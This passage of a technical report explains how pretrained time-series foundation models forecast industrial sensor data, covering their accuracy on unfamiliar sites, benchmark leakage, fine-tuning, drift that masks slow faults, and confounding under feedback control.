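# Failure modes of foundation models for industrial time series and sensor data

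## What are time-series foundation models, and where does industry use them?

A time-series foundation model is a neural network trained once on a large collection of time series from many fields, so that other people can apply it to series from other sources. A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a grid's hourly load, a shop's daily sales or the temperature of a bearing. The network takes the recent past of a series and forecasts what comes next, much as a language model continues a piece of text.

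Earlier forecasters either fitted a small statistical model to each series or trained a neural network on one dataset, and they had to repeat the work for each new dataset. *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data* (Zhang, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from training a model per task to "context construction plus inference", in which the user selects relevant past readings and runs a pretrained model on them. This appeals to plants with thousands of sensors because they could avoid building a separate model for each task. Siemens' *The need for foundation models in industry* makes this commercial case, describing bespoke models as effective but expensive to build.

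### From a machine to a table of numbers

The instruments on a cooling-water pump, for example, measure vibration, bearing temperature, discharge pressure and motor current. Each of these is a channel, which is one column in a table whose rows are moments in time. The sampling rate is how often an instrument records a value. An accelerometer may record thousands of values a second and a thermometer one a minute, so the channels usually need a common time grid before a model can process them together. Averaging is the simple way to do this, but it removes short events.

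The operating state is what the machine is doing, such as standing still, starting up, idling, or running at full load. A vibration level that is normal at full load can be alarming at idle. Sometimes the state has its own channel, such as a speed setting or an on/off flag, but sometimes only the operator knows it.

A covariate is a channel used to forecast another channel. Some covariates, such as outdoor temperature, are known only up to the present. Others, such as a production schedule or a planned shutdown, are also known for the future because people set them in advance.

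### One forecast, step by step

Amazon's Chronos-2 is a good model to work through because the paper *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas. Suppose the pump's thermometer takes a reading once a minute and the operator wants a forecast of the next few hours.

The user first selects a context window, the stretch of past readings that goes into the model. Chronos-2 accepts up to 8,192 past steps and forecasts up to 1,024 future ones, according to the extended *Chronos-2* paper (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026). At one reading a minute, that is 5.7 days of history and 17 hours of forecast. At one reading a second, it is about two and a quarter hours of history. The forecast does not take into account anything that happened to this pump before the window.

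Next comes scaling. Channels arrive in different units and sizes, so the software converts each reading x into

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and the standard deviation come from that channel's own readings in the window. Chronos-2 then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that leaves small values almost unchanged and compresses large ones roughly as a logarithm does. If the bearing has averaged 60 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a reading of 64 °C gives z = 2 and, after the second step, 1.44. A reading of 80 °C gives z = 10, and after the second step only 3.0. Ansari and colleagues chose this to limit the influence of outliers during training. In a machine, of course, the outlier may be the first sign of a fault.

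Scaling removes the absolute level of a signal, which matters more for pumps than for sales. If a second bearing runs at 95 °C with the same pattern of small fluctuations as the first, its scaled numbers are exactly the same. The network therefore has no information about whether the second bearing is dangerously hot. The software reverses the scaling at the end, so the forecast is near 95 °C, but it is as steady as the forecast for the healthy bearing. Someone has to supply the safe temperature limit separately from the model.

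The software ignores missing readings when it computes the mean and standard deviation, then fills them with zeros. An average reading also becomes zero once scaled, so a second row of numbers, the mask, marks which values are real. A third row holds the position in time. The software cuts all three rows into patches, which are short blocks that do not overlap, and a small network turns each patch into a vector, the counterpart of a token in a language model. Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* lists 32 readings per patch of history for Google's current model, and IBM's *Granite TimeSeries PatchTST-FM Model Card* lists 16. With patches of 16, a window of 8,192 readings becomes 512 vectors. The software also adds patches for the hours to be forecast, and the mask marks them as empty. If a covariate's future values are known, they fill the slots.

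The vectors then pass through a transformer, a network whose attention layers update each vector with a weighted mix of others, with weights that depend on the vectors' content. Chronos-2 alternates between attention that mixes patches from different times within a channel and what Ansari and colleagues call group attention, which mixes channels at the same time position. The user groups channels by giving them the same group number; if every channel has a different number, the model forecasts each one independently. The inputs don't include channel names or units, such as whether one column is a pressure and the next a valve position, so the network has to infer any relation between channels from the readings in the window and the patterns it learned in training.

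For every future step, the model outputs 21 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99. According to the model, the reading has a 90% chance of staying below the 0.9 quantile. To convert these values back to degrees, the software computes mean + standard deviation × sinh(output). A scaled 0.9 quantile of 1.2 becomes 60 + 2 × 1.51, or about 63 °C.

In training, the network learns quantiles through a lopsided penalty. For a quantile level q, a true value z and a forecast ẑ, the loss is

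q · max(z − ẑ, 0) + (1 − q) · max(ẑ − z, 0).

At q = 0.9, the loss per unit of error is nine times as large for a forecast that is too low as for one that is too high, so the expected loss is lowest when 90% of outcomes fall below the forecast. Training averages this loss over all forecast steps and all series in a batch.

Older models often forecast the horizon piece by piece, feeding each piece back in as if it had been measured, which lets errors build up. Chronos-2 and Toto 2.0, a model from the IT-monitoring company Datadog, forecast the whole horizon in one pass. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (*Toto 2.0*, 2026) found the Datadog model's single-pass forecasts generally stable up to about 768 steps on synthetic signals.

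### Ways of using a pretrained model

The simplest way to use these models is zero-shot, meaning that the model forecasts a new series without having trained on any data from it. The term is often used more loosely. Ansari and colleagues disclosed that Chronos-2's training data partly overlap with the training portions of some datasets in GIFT-Eval, a standard set of forecasting tests. They also tested a variant trained only on synthetic data to provide strictly zero-shot results.

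Fine-tuning continues the training on data from the target machine or site. IBM says this takes a few minutes for its very small TTM models, and users can turn on channel mixing at this stage. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Stein, 2026) tested Chronos-2 on elementary patterns, such as steady trends and regular cycles, which should be easy to forecast almost perfectly. Fine-tuning improved the model on specific tasks but made it worse on other basic patterns. *Time series foundation models can be few-shot learners* (Sen and Zhou, 2025) describes a method for Google's TimesFM that falls between zero-shot use and fine-tuning, in which further pretraining teaches the model to adapt to example series that the user supplies along with the input.

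A third use relies on the model's embeddings instead of its forecast. Embeddings are vectors inside the network that summarise the shape of a stretch of data, and similar stretches tend to have similar embeddings. An engineer can store the embeddings of the weeks before past breakdowns and check whether the present week's embedding is close to any of them.

Industry uses the model's output in several ways. In plain forecasting, software warns if the forecast reaches a set limit. In anomaly detection, it compares the forecast with the sensor's actual reading. The difference, called the residual, feeds an anomaly score, and a high score triggers an alarm. To estimate remaining life, an engineer can extrapolate a wear indicator until it crosses the level at which the part counts as worn out, or compare the machine's recent history with that of machines that have already failed. In control, the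 forecast helps set a valve or a speed, which changes the readings the model receives next.

### The models of 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, most of these models handled one channel at a time. Of the ten that Ansari and colleagues compared, five accepted only a single series as input, and only three (Chronos-2, Toto 1.0 and the older Moirai 1.0) could forecast several channels jointly. This is a severe limit for equipment such as a pump, because its temperature is hard to interpret without knowing its load. Models released in 2026 have largely removed this limit.

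| Model | Developer and date | Parameters | Several channels jointly | Covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Amazon, October 2025 | 120 million | yes | past, known-future, categorical |
| Toto 2.0 | Datadog, mid-2026 | 4 million to 2.5 billion | yes | past only in Toto 1.0, whose design it largely keeps |
| TimesFM-3 | Google, August 2026 | 331 million | yes | past, known-future |
| PatchTST-FM-r2 | IBM, September 2026 | 385 million | separately, in the original PatchTST design | IBM offers TTM-r3 for control variables |
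| Timestral | Mistral, October 2026 | 5 million to 209 million | yes | past, known-future, categorical |

*This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first Toto, a model with 151 million parameters. It already combined information across channels, because servers produce many related measurements at once. Its successor comes in five sizes, each more accurate than the next smaller one. Google's earlier TimesFM models handled only single series, but Google Research's *TimesFM-3* presents a model that forecasts several targets together. In a comparison in The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026), TimesFM-3 led both GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, a set of 100 tasks that includes covariates. A month later, Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) reported that a smaller model, Timestral, ranked first on both benchmarks and on a third, TIME. Timestral takes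 machine states such as "running" or "under maintenance" directly as categories.

IBM offers different time-series models for different tasks. IBM Research's *IBM's newest time-series models cover a full range of enterprise prediction tasks* recommends PatchTST-FM-r1 for forecasts with quantiles, TTM-r3 where speed matters or control variables must be included, FlowState for data with varied sampling rates, and TSPulse for anomaly detection and search. PatchTST-FM-r2 followed in September, announced in IBM Research's *IBM releases SOTA Granite Time Series PatchTST-FM-r2 model with commercial-friendly license* (2026). The licence matters to industry because Google, by contrast, released the TimesFM-3 weights for non-commercial use only.

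It is unclear how much of the progress comes from clever design. Red Hat Research Quarterly describes PatchTST-FM as a deliberately plain transformer with nothing specific to time series in its attention layers. Its r1 version still went on to lead the GIFT-Eval benchmark for probabilistic forecasts among replicable models without data leakage. Ansari and colleagues likewise hold that training data often matter more than architecture.

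Toto 2.0's base models were trained on Datadog's own IT metrics (42.5%), such as processor load and response times, and on synthetic series (57.5%). Google lists a public collection of time series, Wikipedia page views, search trends and synthetic data as training data for TimesFM-3. Chronos-2 learned about relations between channels entirely from synthetic data, which contained mathematically varied relations but none recorded from real machines. Its developers generated single series with random trends and cycles and then coupled them. Some couplings act at the same instant, as when several sensors on a machine respond to a change of load, and others act with a delay, as when one variable drives another some steps later.

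Ansari and colleagues found that using covariates greatly improved the model's forecasts on the 42 fev-bench tasks that include them. On the 26 tasks with several channels and no covariates, using the channels together brought only modest gains. They suggest this may be because a long history of a single variable can already carry much of the information about the whole system. Stein found that, in forecasts of real sensor data, the models consistently underused leading indicators, which are signals that move before the target does. The two findings are compatible, since a model can gain from a covariate on average and still leave much of its information unused. Stein's finding matters more to a plant engineer, who relies on leading indicators for early warning.

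### What companies have deployed

The clearest industrial example comes from Siemens, by its own account. Its machine-monitoring product, Senseye Predictive Maintenance, runs a model called Chronicle. In Siemens' *Building a time-series foundation model*, James Loach, head of research at Senseye, says the team first tried to train its own model, then adopted Amazon's Chronos and specialised it over about 18 months. Customers had been using Chronicle for about six months at the time of the interview, which Automation Alley's *AI Spectrum Podcast* (2025) listed on 13 October 2025. They therefore started using it in spring 2025 or earlier, before Chronos-2 came out. Unless Siemens has since replaced the base model, Chronicle is built on an earlier version of Chronos, which forecasts each channel separately.

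Senseye uses Chronicle for a narrow task. A customer sets a limit, for instance on motor current, and Senseye warns when the forecast approaches it. This is sensible because the customer supplies the knowledge of absolute levels that scaling removes. Loach presents anomaly detection and matching past failures mainly as further uses, and says the model would have to become lighter and cheaper before it took over anomaly detection.

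In a later interview, Siemens' *Building an AI foundation for a smarter digital enterprise Podcast*, Loach describes a two-stage system in which statistical methods and Chronicle search the incoming data for anything interesting, and language models then help decide what becomes an alert. Loach also says Senseye considers the narrow problem of forecasting "solved". Neither interview gives an error rate, a count of missed failures or a customer's name. The interviews are good evidence that a time-series foundation model is in commercial use on industrial machines, but weak evidence of how well it works there.

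Few industrial deployments are documented outside Siemens. *Bringing Chronos-2 Forecasting to Amazon Timestream for InfluxDB* (Barnett, 2026) announced on 1 December that Chronos-2 would come to a database service that companies use for sensor data. This will make the model easily available to many plants, but it is not yet a deployment in one. Mistral gives an illustrative example of a plant in which Timestral flags a faulty pump and software agents look for the cause. IBM names manufacturing and grid monitoring as applications of its TTM models and counts more than 37 million downloads, but that count doesn't separate industrial use from other uses, such as coursework. The Amazon case studies in Zhang et al. concern cloud databases. *NISCO And Huawei Scale Industrial AI For Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a press release in Automation World, presents a "large model" for steelmaking that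 combines industrial AI with digital twins (simulated copies of equipment), but this description would fit many systems other than a time-series foundation model.

### Why errors here differ from errors in sales forecasts

Many of the methods and tests in this field come from work on retail, energy demand and web traffic. A shop that overestimates demand is left with unsold stock and finds out within days. If it sells thousands of products, it has thousands of forecast errors to learn from.

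When a model monitors a pump, small errors over a thousand ordinary hours do little harm, but one error in the hour before a bearing seizes can wreck the shaft, release the pump's contents or injure someone nearby. The averaged training loss gives that hour no extra weight. There are also few such hours to learn from, because maintenance crews replace parts before they break. The examples that remain often lack labels. Sensor records don't mark which stretches were faulty, so someone has to match them with repair logs, as Senseye does through its customers' maintenance systems.

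Equipment also lasts for decades. Over that time crews overhaul it, replace its sensors and run new products through it, so a test from the first year only partly reflects the current machine. At one reading a minute, Chronos-2's longest context window covers less than six days, which is too short to show slow wear. Taking one reading a day extends the window to 22 years, but reduces a bearing that overheats and seizes in an afternoon to a single point.

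## How accurate are they on machines and sites they were not trained on?

In several tests from 2026, the best pretrained models forecast electricity and heat demand at unfamiliar sites more accurately than models trained on those sites. Their accuracy depends on having weeks of recent history and, for wind and solar power, a weather forecast. In tests with older models and shorter histories, the pretrained models were less accurate than the site-trained ones, sometimes by a wide margin. All of these tests covered demand, generation, prices or server traffic rather than machine condition, so an engineer monitoring a pump has to extrapolate from results on power grids and heating networks.

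### What changes in a plant, and what the window can show

Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives later, takes several forms in industrial plants. A zero-shot model can adjust to a change only if its context window includes data affected by that change.

| Change | Example | What a longer window adds |
|---|---|---|
| New machine type | a compressor unlike anything in the training data | its normal rhythm, after a few cycles, but no event that has yet to happen to it |
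| New operating state | the first run at full load | nothing before that run, and afterwards one example |
| Ageing | a bearing that wears over three years | little, unless coarse readings stretch the window over months |
| Maintenance | a new impeller | the step in level, along with more readings from before the repair |
| Changed sampling rate | a reading every ten seconds instead of every minute | enough cycles to recognise the pattern at its new length |

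A daily cycle takes 1,440 steps at one reading a minute and 8,640 at one every ten seconds. Chronos-2's longest window is 8,192 steps, so at the faster rate it covers less than a day.

After maintenance, a longer window could reduce accuracy, because most of its readings show how the machine behaved before the work. In *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting*, Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) call it an open question whether pretrained models can quickly separate the readings after a change from the older ones. In their tests on district heating, windows longer than 12 weeks did not improve accuracy further.

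### Tests with poor zero-shot results

The starkest failure was on data from Huawei's cloud service. In *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025) forecast the number of function requests in four data-centre regions, using 50 series with one value every five minutes for 30 days. They ran six pretrained models zero-shot, with no training on this data: TimesFM, Chronos, Moirai, TTM, Mamba4Cast and VisionTS, which is an image model applied to time series. They compared these with two simple baselines, one that repeats the last day and a linear model that they refitted every 200 steps on all the data so far.

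In tests by Toner and colleagues, copying the last day beat all six models in all 12 combinations of dataset and horizon. TimesFM's error was 1.8 to 3.6 times that of the copy, and Mamba4Cast's was up to seven times as large. VisionTS beat the linear baseline in five of the 12 comparisons, so Toner and colleagues overstate their results when they write that no pretrained model did as well as that baseline. VisionTS achieved those five wins largely by copying the last day too. On one dataset, its forecasts had a median correlation of 0.9992 with the copied day.

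Some forecasts were also erratic. Moirai's forecast was sensible at one moment, chaotic five minutes later and sensible again five minutes after that, although the window had moved by only one reading each time. In another example, TimesFM, Chronos and Mamba4Cast missed a clear daily pattern, while TTM reproduced its shape but not its spikes. In a plant, a chaotic forecast could set off a false alarm, and a forecast that misses a spike could leave operators unaware of an overload.

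The set-up did make the task harder. The window held 520 readings, or 43 hours, which is less than two daily cycles, whereas the copying method had the cycle length built in. The test used small versions of Chronos and Moirai.

Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) tested whether zero-shot accuracy depends on how closely a series resembles the pretraining data in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* They gave TimesFM, TimeGPT and TiRex windows of 512 readings from artificial series. For sums of sine waves with related periods, the mean absolute error over the next 128 steps was 0.11 for TiRex and 0.13 for TimesFM. For sine waves with unrelated periods, it was about 1.1 for both. All three models also performed poorly on two years of daily electricity use from a single home. After fine-tuning on that home's data, TimesFM, which has about 500 million parameters,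 had an error of 4.49. SAMFormer, a network with fewer than 50,000 parameters trained only on the home's data, had an error of 4.28.

Karaouli and colleagues conclude that zero-shot ability is tied to the domains in the pretraining data. This is plausible, but they never varied the pretraining data, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. The irregular sine waves are harder for any method, since the window shows only part of the combined cycle, and one household's electricity use may simply be hard to predict. With the same window and horizon, TiRex scored 3.78 zero-shot, which is better than both trained models, though the comparison is only fair if the test periods were the same.

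A larger test on the Texas grid had similarly poor results. Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, forecast solar power, wind power and load a day ahead. The best zero-shot model, TimesFM, had mean absolute errors of 7.8 to 9.3% of the peak value, compared with 3.2 to 4.1% for a Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) trained on a year of this data.

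### Tests in which zero-shot models beat fitted ones

*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner et al., 2026) made the broadest comparison, with 54 datasets that include industrial loads, wind farms, heat pumps and electricity prices. Its baselines were random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees and do well in energy forecasting competitions. The tree models trained on each target's full history, with automatic tuning and selection of inputs, while the pretrained models received only the input window. The error measure was the root mean squared error divided by the average size of the signal. Chronos-2, given weather forecasts and calendar data where relevant, had a median error of 0.472, which is 23% lower than XGBoost's 0.611.

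The lead varied widely by type of data. For national and industrial loads, the median error was 0.038, against 0.052 for the best tree model. For household loads, the two were nearly equal, at 0.791 and 0.783. For grid reserve activation, every model's median error was more than twice the average size of the signal.

Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, used as baselines four neural networks trained on about 3.5 years of hourly load from New England, California and an unnamed North American utility. With past data only, zero-shot Chronos-2's next-day forecast error was 9 to 13% lower than that of TimesNet, the best trained network. When both models also received the true future values of covariates such as temperature, TimesNet matched or slightly outperformed Chronos-2 on all three grids. Errors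 in those future values reduced Chronos-2's accuracy more than TimesNet's in most cases.

Spoek and colleagues tested forecasts of heat demand on a growing network of 11 buildings in Munich and on a network that supplies most of Flensburg. Their baselines ranged from copying the previous day to boosted trees and neural networks, all trained on data from 2023 and tested on data from 2024. The zero-shot models Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS beat every baseline in both cities. In Munich, their typical errors were 12.5% and 13.1% of the mean load, respectively. The main test used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so errors in daily operation would probably be larger.

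These sites all had some past readings. A newly built plant has none, and pretraining helps far less there. In *Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories* (2026), a study of new solar plants, errors roughly doubled when the models received no past readings. Under that condition, Prophet, an older statistical forecaster, was marginally the best on one of the two datasets. When the input included some real readings, the pretrained models' errors were 1.7 to 2 times lower than Prophet's.

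### What explains the disagreement

| Test | Pretrained models | History in the window | Future covariates | Zero-shot result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and colleagues | older, some very small | 43 hours | none | worse than copying the last day |
| Za'ter and Hodge | older | at most about two days | none | more than twice the error of a trained TFT |
| Obermeier and colleagues | recent | one week to 83 days | weather forecast, calendar | 23% below XGBoost |
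| Kaljevic and colleagues | recent | up to 341 days | none | 9 to 13% below TimesNet |
| Spoek and colleagues | recent | 12 weeks | actual temperature | below all trained baselines |

The length of the history given to the model probably matters most, because a zero-shot model has no other information about the site. A network trained on a year of the site's readings can work from just two days of them, but a pretrained model can't pick up the site's weekly pattern from the same two days. Obermeier and colleagues found that accuracy improved with longer windows up to about 2,000 steps, roughly three weeks at one reading every 15 minutes, and then levelled off. Kaljevic and colleagues may have biased their comparison in favour of the pretrained models, because they gave the trained networks only a one-week window but tried several lengths for the pretrained models and reported the best result.

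Weather data improve forecasts of wind and solar power. According to *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026), this is because most of the skill in a day-ahead forecast comes from the weather forecast and little from past output. In tests by Obermeier and colleagues, Chronos-2's median error on wind and solar data was 0.562 from past output alone, worse than XGBoost's 0.508. With weather covariates, Chronos-2's error fell to 0.347. Forecasts of grid load depend less on weather data. Moirai 2.0, which uses only past load, beat TimesNet on all three grids that Kaljevic and colleagues studied.

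The kind of signal also affects accuracy. Adding up many consumers smooths out individual behaviour, and Obermeier and colleagues found that errors fell steadily as they combined more of them. Function requests in a data centre, by contrast, are full of spikes. A single machine, with its starts, stops and operator decisions, may well resemble a household or a server more than a national grid, and pretrained models had little or no advantage on households and servers. No study has changed the model, the window, the covariates and the signal one at a time, so how much each contributes is a matter of judgement.

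### Leakage, and what a leaderboard score is worth

Pretrained models do well on public leaderboards. In a GIFT-Eval snapshot in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), three zero-shot models beat every listed statistical and neural baseline. Such scores are evidence of accuracy at unseen plants only if the benchmark data were new to the model, which is hard to establish. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the datasets behind 22 published models and found that only 6% of 401 datasets had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. Some models were trained on an Australian electricity dataset that others used as a zero-shot test. Copies of datasets circulate under different names, scales and sampling rates, so even careful developers can miss an overlap.

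Leakage can also be indirect, when the model trains on a different series that reacted to the same events. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment that tested models on Madrid's metro traffic. A model that had trained on bus, road and train traffic from the test period had a 43% lower error than one whose training data stopped earlier. They then tested a weaker form of leakage by training a small network on 484 series, only seven of them stock indices, and forecasting an eighth index, the S&P 500, through the 2020 crash. When the data for the seven indices ran to December 2020 instead of stopping in December 2019, the error up to 1 May was about 12% lower. An industrial equivalent would be training on one production line's data from a power cut and testing on the neighbouring line's data from the same power cut.

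It is less clear how much this leakage inflates the scores of released models. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) compared rain gauges whose records are in Chronos's training files with nearby gauges whose records are not. The gauges in the files were no easier to forecast. After correcting for differences in difficulty, they found that the data were consistent with an advantage of at most 5 to 6% of the model's loss. They also planted copies of test series in training data, and most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures before their forecasts measurably improved. They estimated that each day of the rain records came up about once in Chronos's pretraining. But daily rainfall is irregular, and they don't claim that leakage is harmless elsewhere.

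GIFT-Eval supplies about 230 billion data points for pretraining, separate from its test data, and flags models whose developers disclose an overlap, but it doesn't adjust their scores. *fev-bench* (2025) also relies on disclosure, but replaces a model's result with an imputed one on any task whose data the model was trained on. *TS-ICL* (2026) cites overlaps with fev-bench of 28% for Moirai 2.0 and 10% for TimesFM 2.5. The fev-bench developers accept that a fixed public benchmark cannot rule out leakage entirely. *TS-Arena* (2025) presents an alternative that collects forecasts before the values exist.

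Leakage probably doesn't explain the good results on energy data. TabPFN-TS trained only on synthetic tables, so it cannot have memorised Munich's heat demand, yet it beat all the trained baselines on that data. When Obermeier and colleagues kept only the datasets least likely to have leaked, Chronos-2 still beat XGBoost, by 0.38 to 0.46.

A plant engineer has more reason to worry about averaging. On fev-bench, Ansari and colleagues report a skill score of 35.5% for Chronos-2, meaning that its error was on average 35.5% lower than a simple baseline's. The 95% interval, from 31.6 to 39.5%, covers only uncertainty about that average, and results on individual series vary far more. In tests by Obermeier and colleagues, the middle 80% of Chronos-2's errors ran from 0.218 to 0.902. Rankings also depend heavily on the choice of test datasets. Meyer and colleagues cite a finding that 46% of the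 models compared could appear to be the best if just four datasets were chosen freely.

A leaderboard can help an engineer choose two or three models to try, but it can't predict their error on a particular compressor. To estimate that, the engineer needs to test them on the compressor's own recent data. A supplier with many customers could also copy the test design in *UniWind* (2026), which excludes whole wind farms from training and, in a stricter version, every farm in the target farm's region.

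### Fine-tuning and updating as remedies

Fine-tuning helped most where zero-shot forecasts were poor. In Za'ter and Hodge's tests, a full year of Texas data cut TimesFM's solar error from 9.3% to 3.7% of peak output, slightly better than the TFT. With a fifth of the data, about ten weeks, the error was still 8.4%. Their tables contradict their statement that pretrained models often need only this fifth to beat conventional networks trained on the whole year. For solar power, the best pretrained model had an error of 7.8% after ten weeks of data, while an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had 6.7% after the full year. Pretraining does help when all models have little data. With the same ten weeks, the LSTM's error was 27%.

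The same study has the most useful result for a company with many similar machines. Za'ter and Hodge withheld about 45% of the wind and solar sites, all in the northeast of the grid, and fine-tuned on the rest. TimesFM's solar error rose from 3.7% at familiar sites to 4.7% at the withheld ones, while the LSTM's rose from 6.7% to 12.4%. Models may transfer less well between real machines, because the dataset's makers calculated its wind and solar figures from weather records, using the same method for every site, instead of taking meter readings.

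Where zero-shot forecasts are already good, fine-tuning can make them better or worse. Kaljevic and colleagues, who had years of data and used a very low learning rate, lowered Chronos-2's error by a further 4 to 6% on their three grids. Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, also report consistent gains. Obermeier and colleagues fine-tuned on one series per dataset and saw an improvement in only a minority of cases. The fine-tuned model's median error was 0.599, compared with 0.472 for the zero-shot model with covariates, although the fine-tuned model also ranked first more often than any other. Obermeier and colleagues suspect that overfitting or the loss of patterns learned in pretraining caused the worse results, which would fit Stein's finding that fine-tuning on one pattern can worsen performance on others. They also note that Chronos-2's documentation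 recommends fine-tuning only for collections of roughly a hundred series or more.

Retraining also takes time, because the operator of a fitted model has to detect the shift, collect enough new data, retrain and redeploy before the forecasts are reliable again (*CLOUDADV*, 2026). In Munich's growing heating network, an automatic detector flagged 149 such shifts in four years. A zero-shot model avoids this cycle because its input window moves forward with every reading. Obermeier and colleagues expect this to avoid much retraining, though they did not test it.

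The moving window is also a hazard for monitoring systems, because the model gradually comes to treat a developing fault as normal. None of these studies measured this effect, but it follows from the way the models process their input. Suppose a bearing normally runs at 60 °C, with a standard deviation of about 2 °C, and starts to warm by 0.2 °C a day. Over a 5.7-day window it warms by 1.1 °C, which is less than its ordinary fluctuation. The forecast rises with the readings and lags by less than a degree, so the residual stays small. After two months the bearing runs at 72 °C, six standard deviations above its healthy level, but the residual is much the same as on the first day. Regular fine-tuning on recent data would also train the model to treat the drift as normal.

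Simple data cleaning won't prevent this. Spoek and colleagues, for example, flagged readings at or below zero and runs of three or more identical values, which catches a dead sensor but misses a slowly warming bearing. It is safer to compare new readings with a fixed reference from a period when engineers had confirmed the machine was healthy, and to update that reference only after an inspection or a logged repair. The log is needed because a new bearing and a failing one can shift the temperature by the same few degrees.

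## Do they learn how a plant works, or only which signals move together?

In the tests published so far, these models mostly learn which signals move together, and they make only partial use of that. They can rely on a relation that will later stop holding. Researchers have shown this in current models, but only on simulated data. The models can also make the opposite error and ignore a relation that does hold, which researchers have shown both in simulations and on real measurements.

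In sensor data, a spurious correlation is a relation between channels that holds in the records but fails when an operator intervenes or an engineer retunes a controller. It can still be useful for forecasting as long as the plant runs as before, but a model that relies on it can be wrong about the effect of changing a setting.

### How a controller reverses a relation

Suppose a reactor's temperature T depends on a heat disturbance d and the coolant flow u, all measured as departures from normal:

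T = d − 0.5u.

In a simple reactor, each extra unit of coolant u lowers the temperature T by half a degree, and a controller opens the coolant valve in proportion to the temperature, u = 4T. If d is the temperature without coolant, then T = d − 2T, so T = d/3 and u = 4d/3. The sensors record T and u but not d. When d rises by 3, T rises by 1 and u by 4, so in the records T rises by 0.25 for each extra unit of coolant. But if an operator switches the controller off and adds a unit by hand, T falls by 0.5. A model that has only the records would likely forecast a hotter reactor when someone plans more cooling.

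The ratio of 0.25 is one divided by the controller's gain of 4, so it contains no information about the reactor. If an engineer doubles the gain to 8, the ratio falls to 0.125, although the reactor is the same.

Control engineers have known for decades that feedback can bias models estimated from a plant's data. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) explains that feedback makes a plant's input depend on its noise, and that most standard subspace methods, a widely used family, then give biased estimates. *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (2020) reports a significant bias when engineers estimate a machine's behaviour directly from its input and output under feedback.

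The usual remedy is to add a small, known test signal c to the valve command, so that u = 4T + c. With the controller still running, each unit of c lowers T by 1/6 and raises u by 1/3. Dividing −1/6 by 1/3 gives −0.5, the true effect of the coolant. This works because nothing in the plant influences c. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses an injected signal in the same way.

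The example is extreme because only the disturbance moves the valve. In real plants, operators also change set points, which adds some independent variation. *Closed-Loop Koopman Operator Approximation* (2023) notes that the bias is sometimes too small to justify more complex methods.

### Wrong answers to what-if questions

Users can ask what-if questions of models that accept known future covariates. For example, a user enters a planned coolant flow, then a higher one, and interprets the difference between the two forecasts as the effect of the extra coolant. In *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, Bai (2026) tested whether this interpretation is justified for four models.

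In the simulated systems, a cause Z drives both a control X and an outcome Y, just as the heat disturbance drives both coolant and temperature. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit at the first step. Bai gave each model 512 past steps and compared its predictions from two kinds of history, one in which Z influenced X and one in which X varied independently of Z. A model that had identified the effect of X would make the same prediction from both, so the gap between the predictions measures how much of the predicted response is association rather than the effect of X.

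| Model | Gap with Z hidden | Gap with Z's past and future supplied | Effect reported when X has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with a regression layer for covariates | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The last two models ran on a smaller set of systems, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, and the columns matter more. With Z hidden, no method can recover the true effect from the ordinary records, so it would be unfair to blame the models for their errors in that column. Plain least-squares regression also gives an effect of 0.42 where there is none, although three of the four models were further off.

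The most important test is in the middle column, where Bai supplied Z's past and future values. With these, regression recovered the effect and closed its gap entirely. Chronos-2 closed a little under half of its gap, and TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5 each closed about a tenth. TiRex-2 failed differently, because adding Z reduced its response to X from 0.97 to 0.63 even when X had varied independently.

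The missing information does seem to get into the network, since a linear classifier could tell the two kinds of history apart 96% of the time using Chronos-2's internal vectors. Bai takes this to mean that the model represents the confounding but still outputs the association. The same kind of classifier did even better on summary statistics of the raw data, so a more cautious reading is that the network passes the information along without using it.

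None of these simulated systems contained a controller that reacts to Y, so the claim that a pretrained model would get the coolant question backwards is an inference. It is a close one, because in both cases a hidden cause moves the control and the outcome together. The claim that a model fine-tuned at one site will rely on that site's quirks, such as a sensor that crews always recalibrate just before an overhaul, is a less direct inference, because the evidence comes from other areas of machine learning. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, studied such shortcuts in ordinary neural networks that classify time series.

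### Weak responses on real equipment

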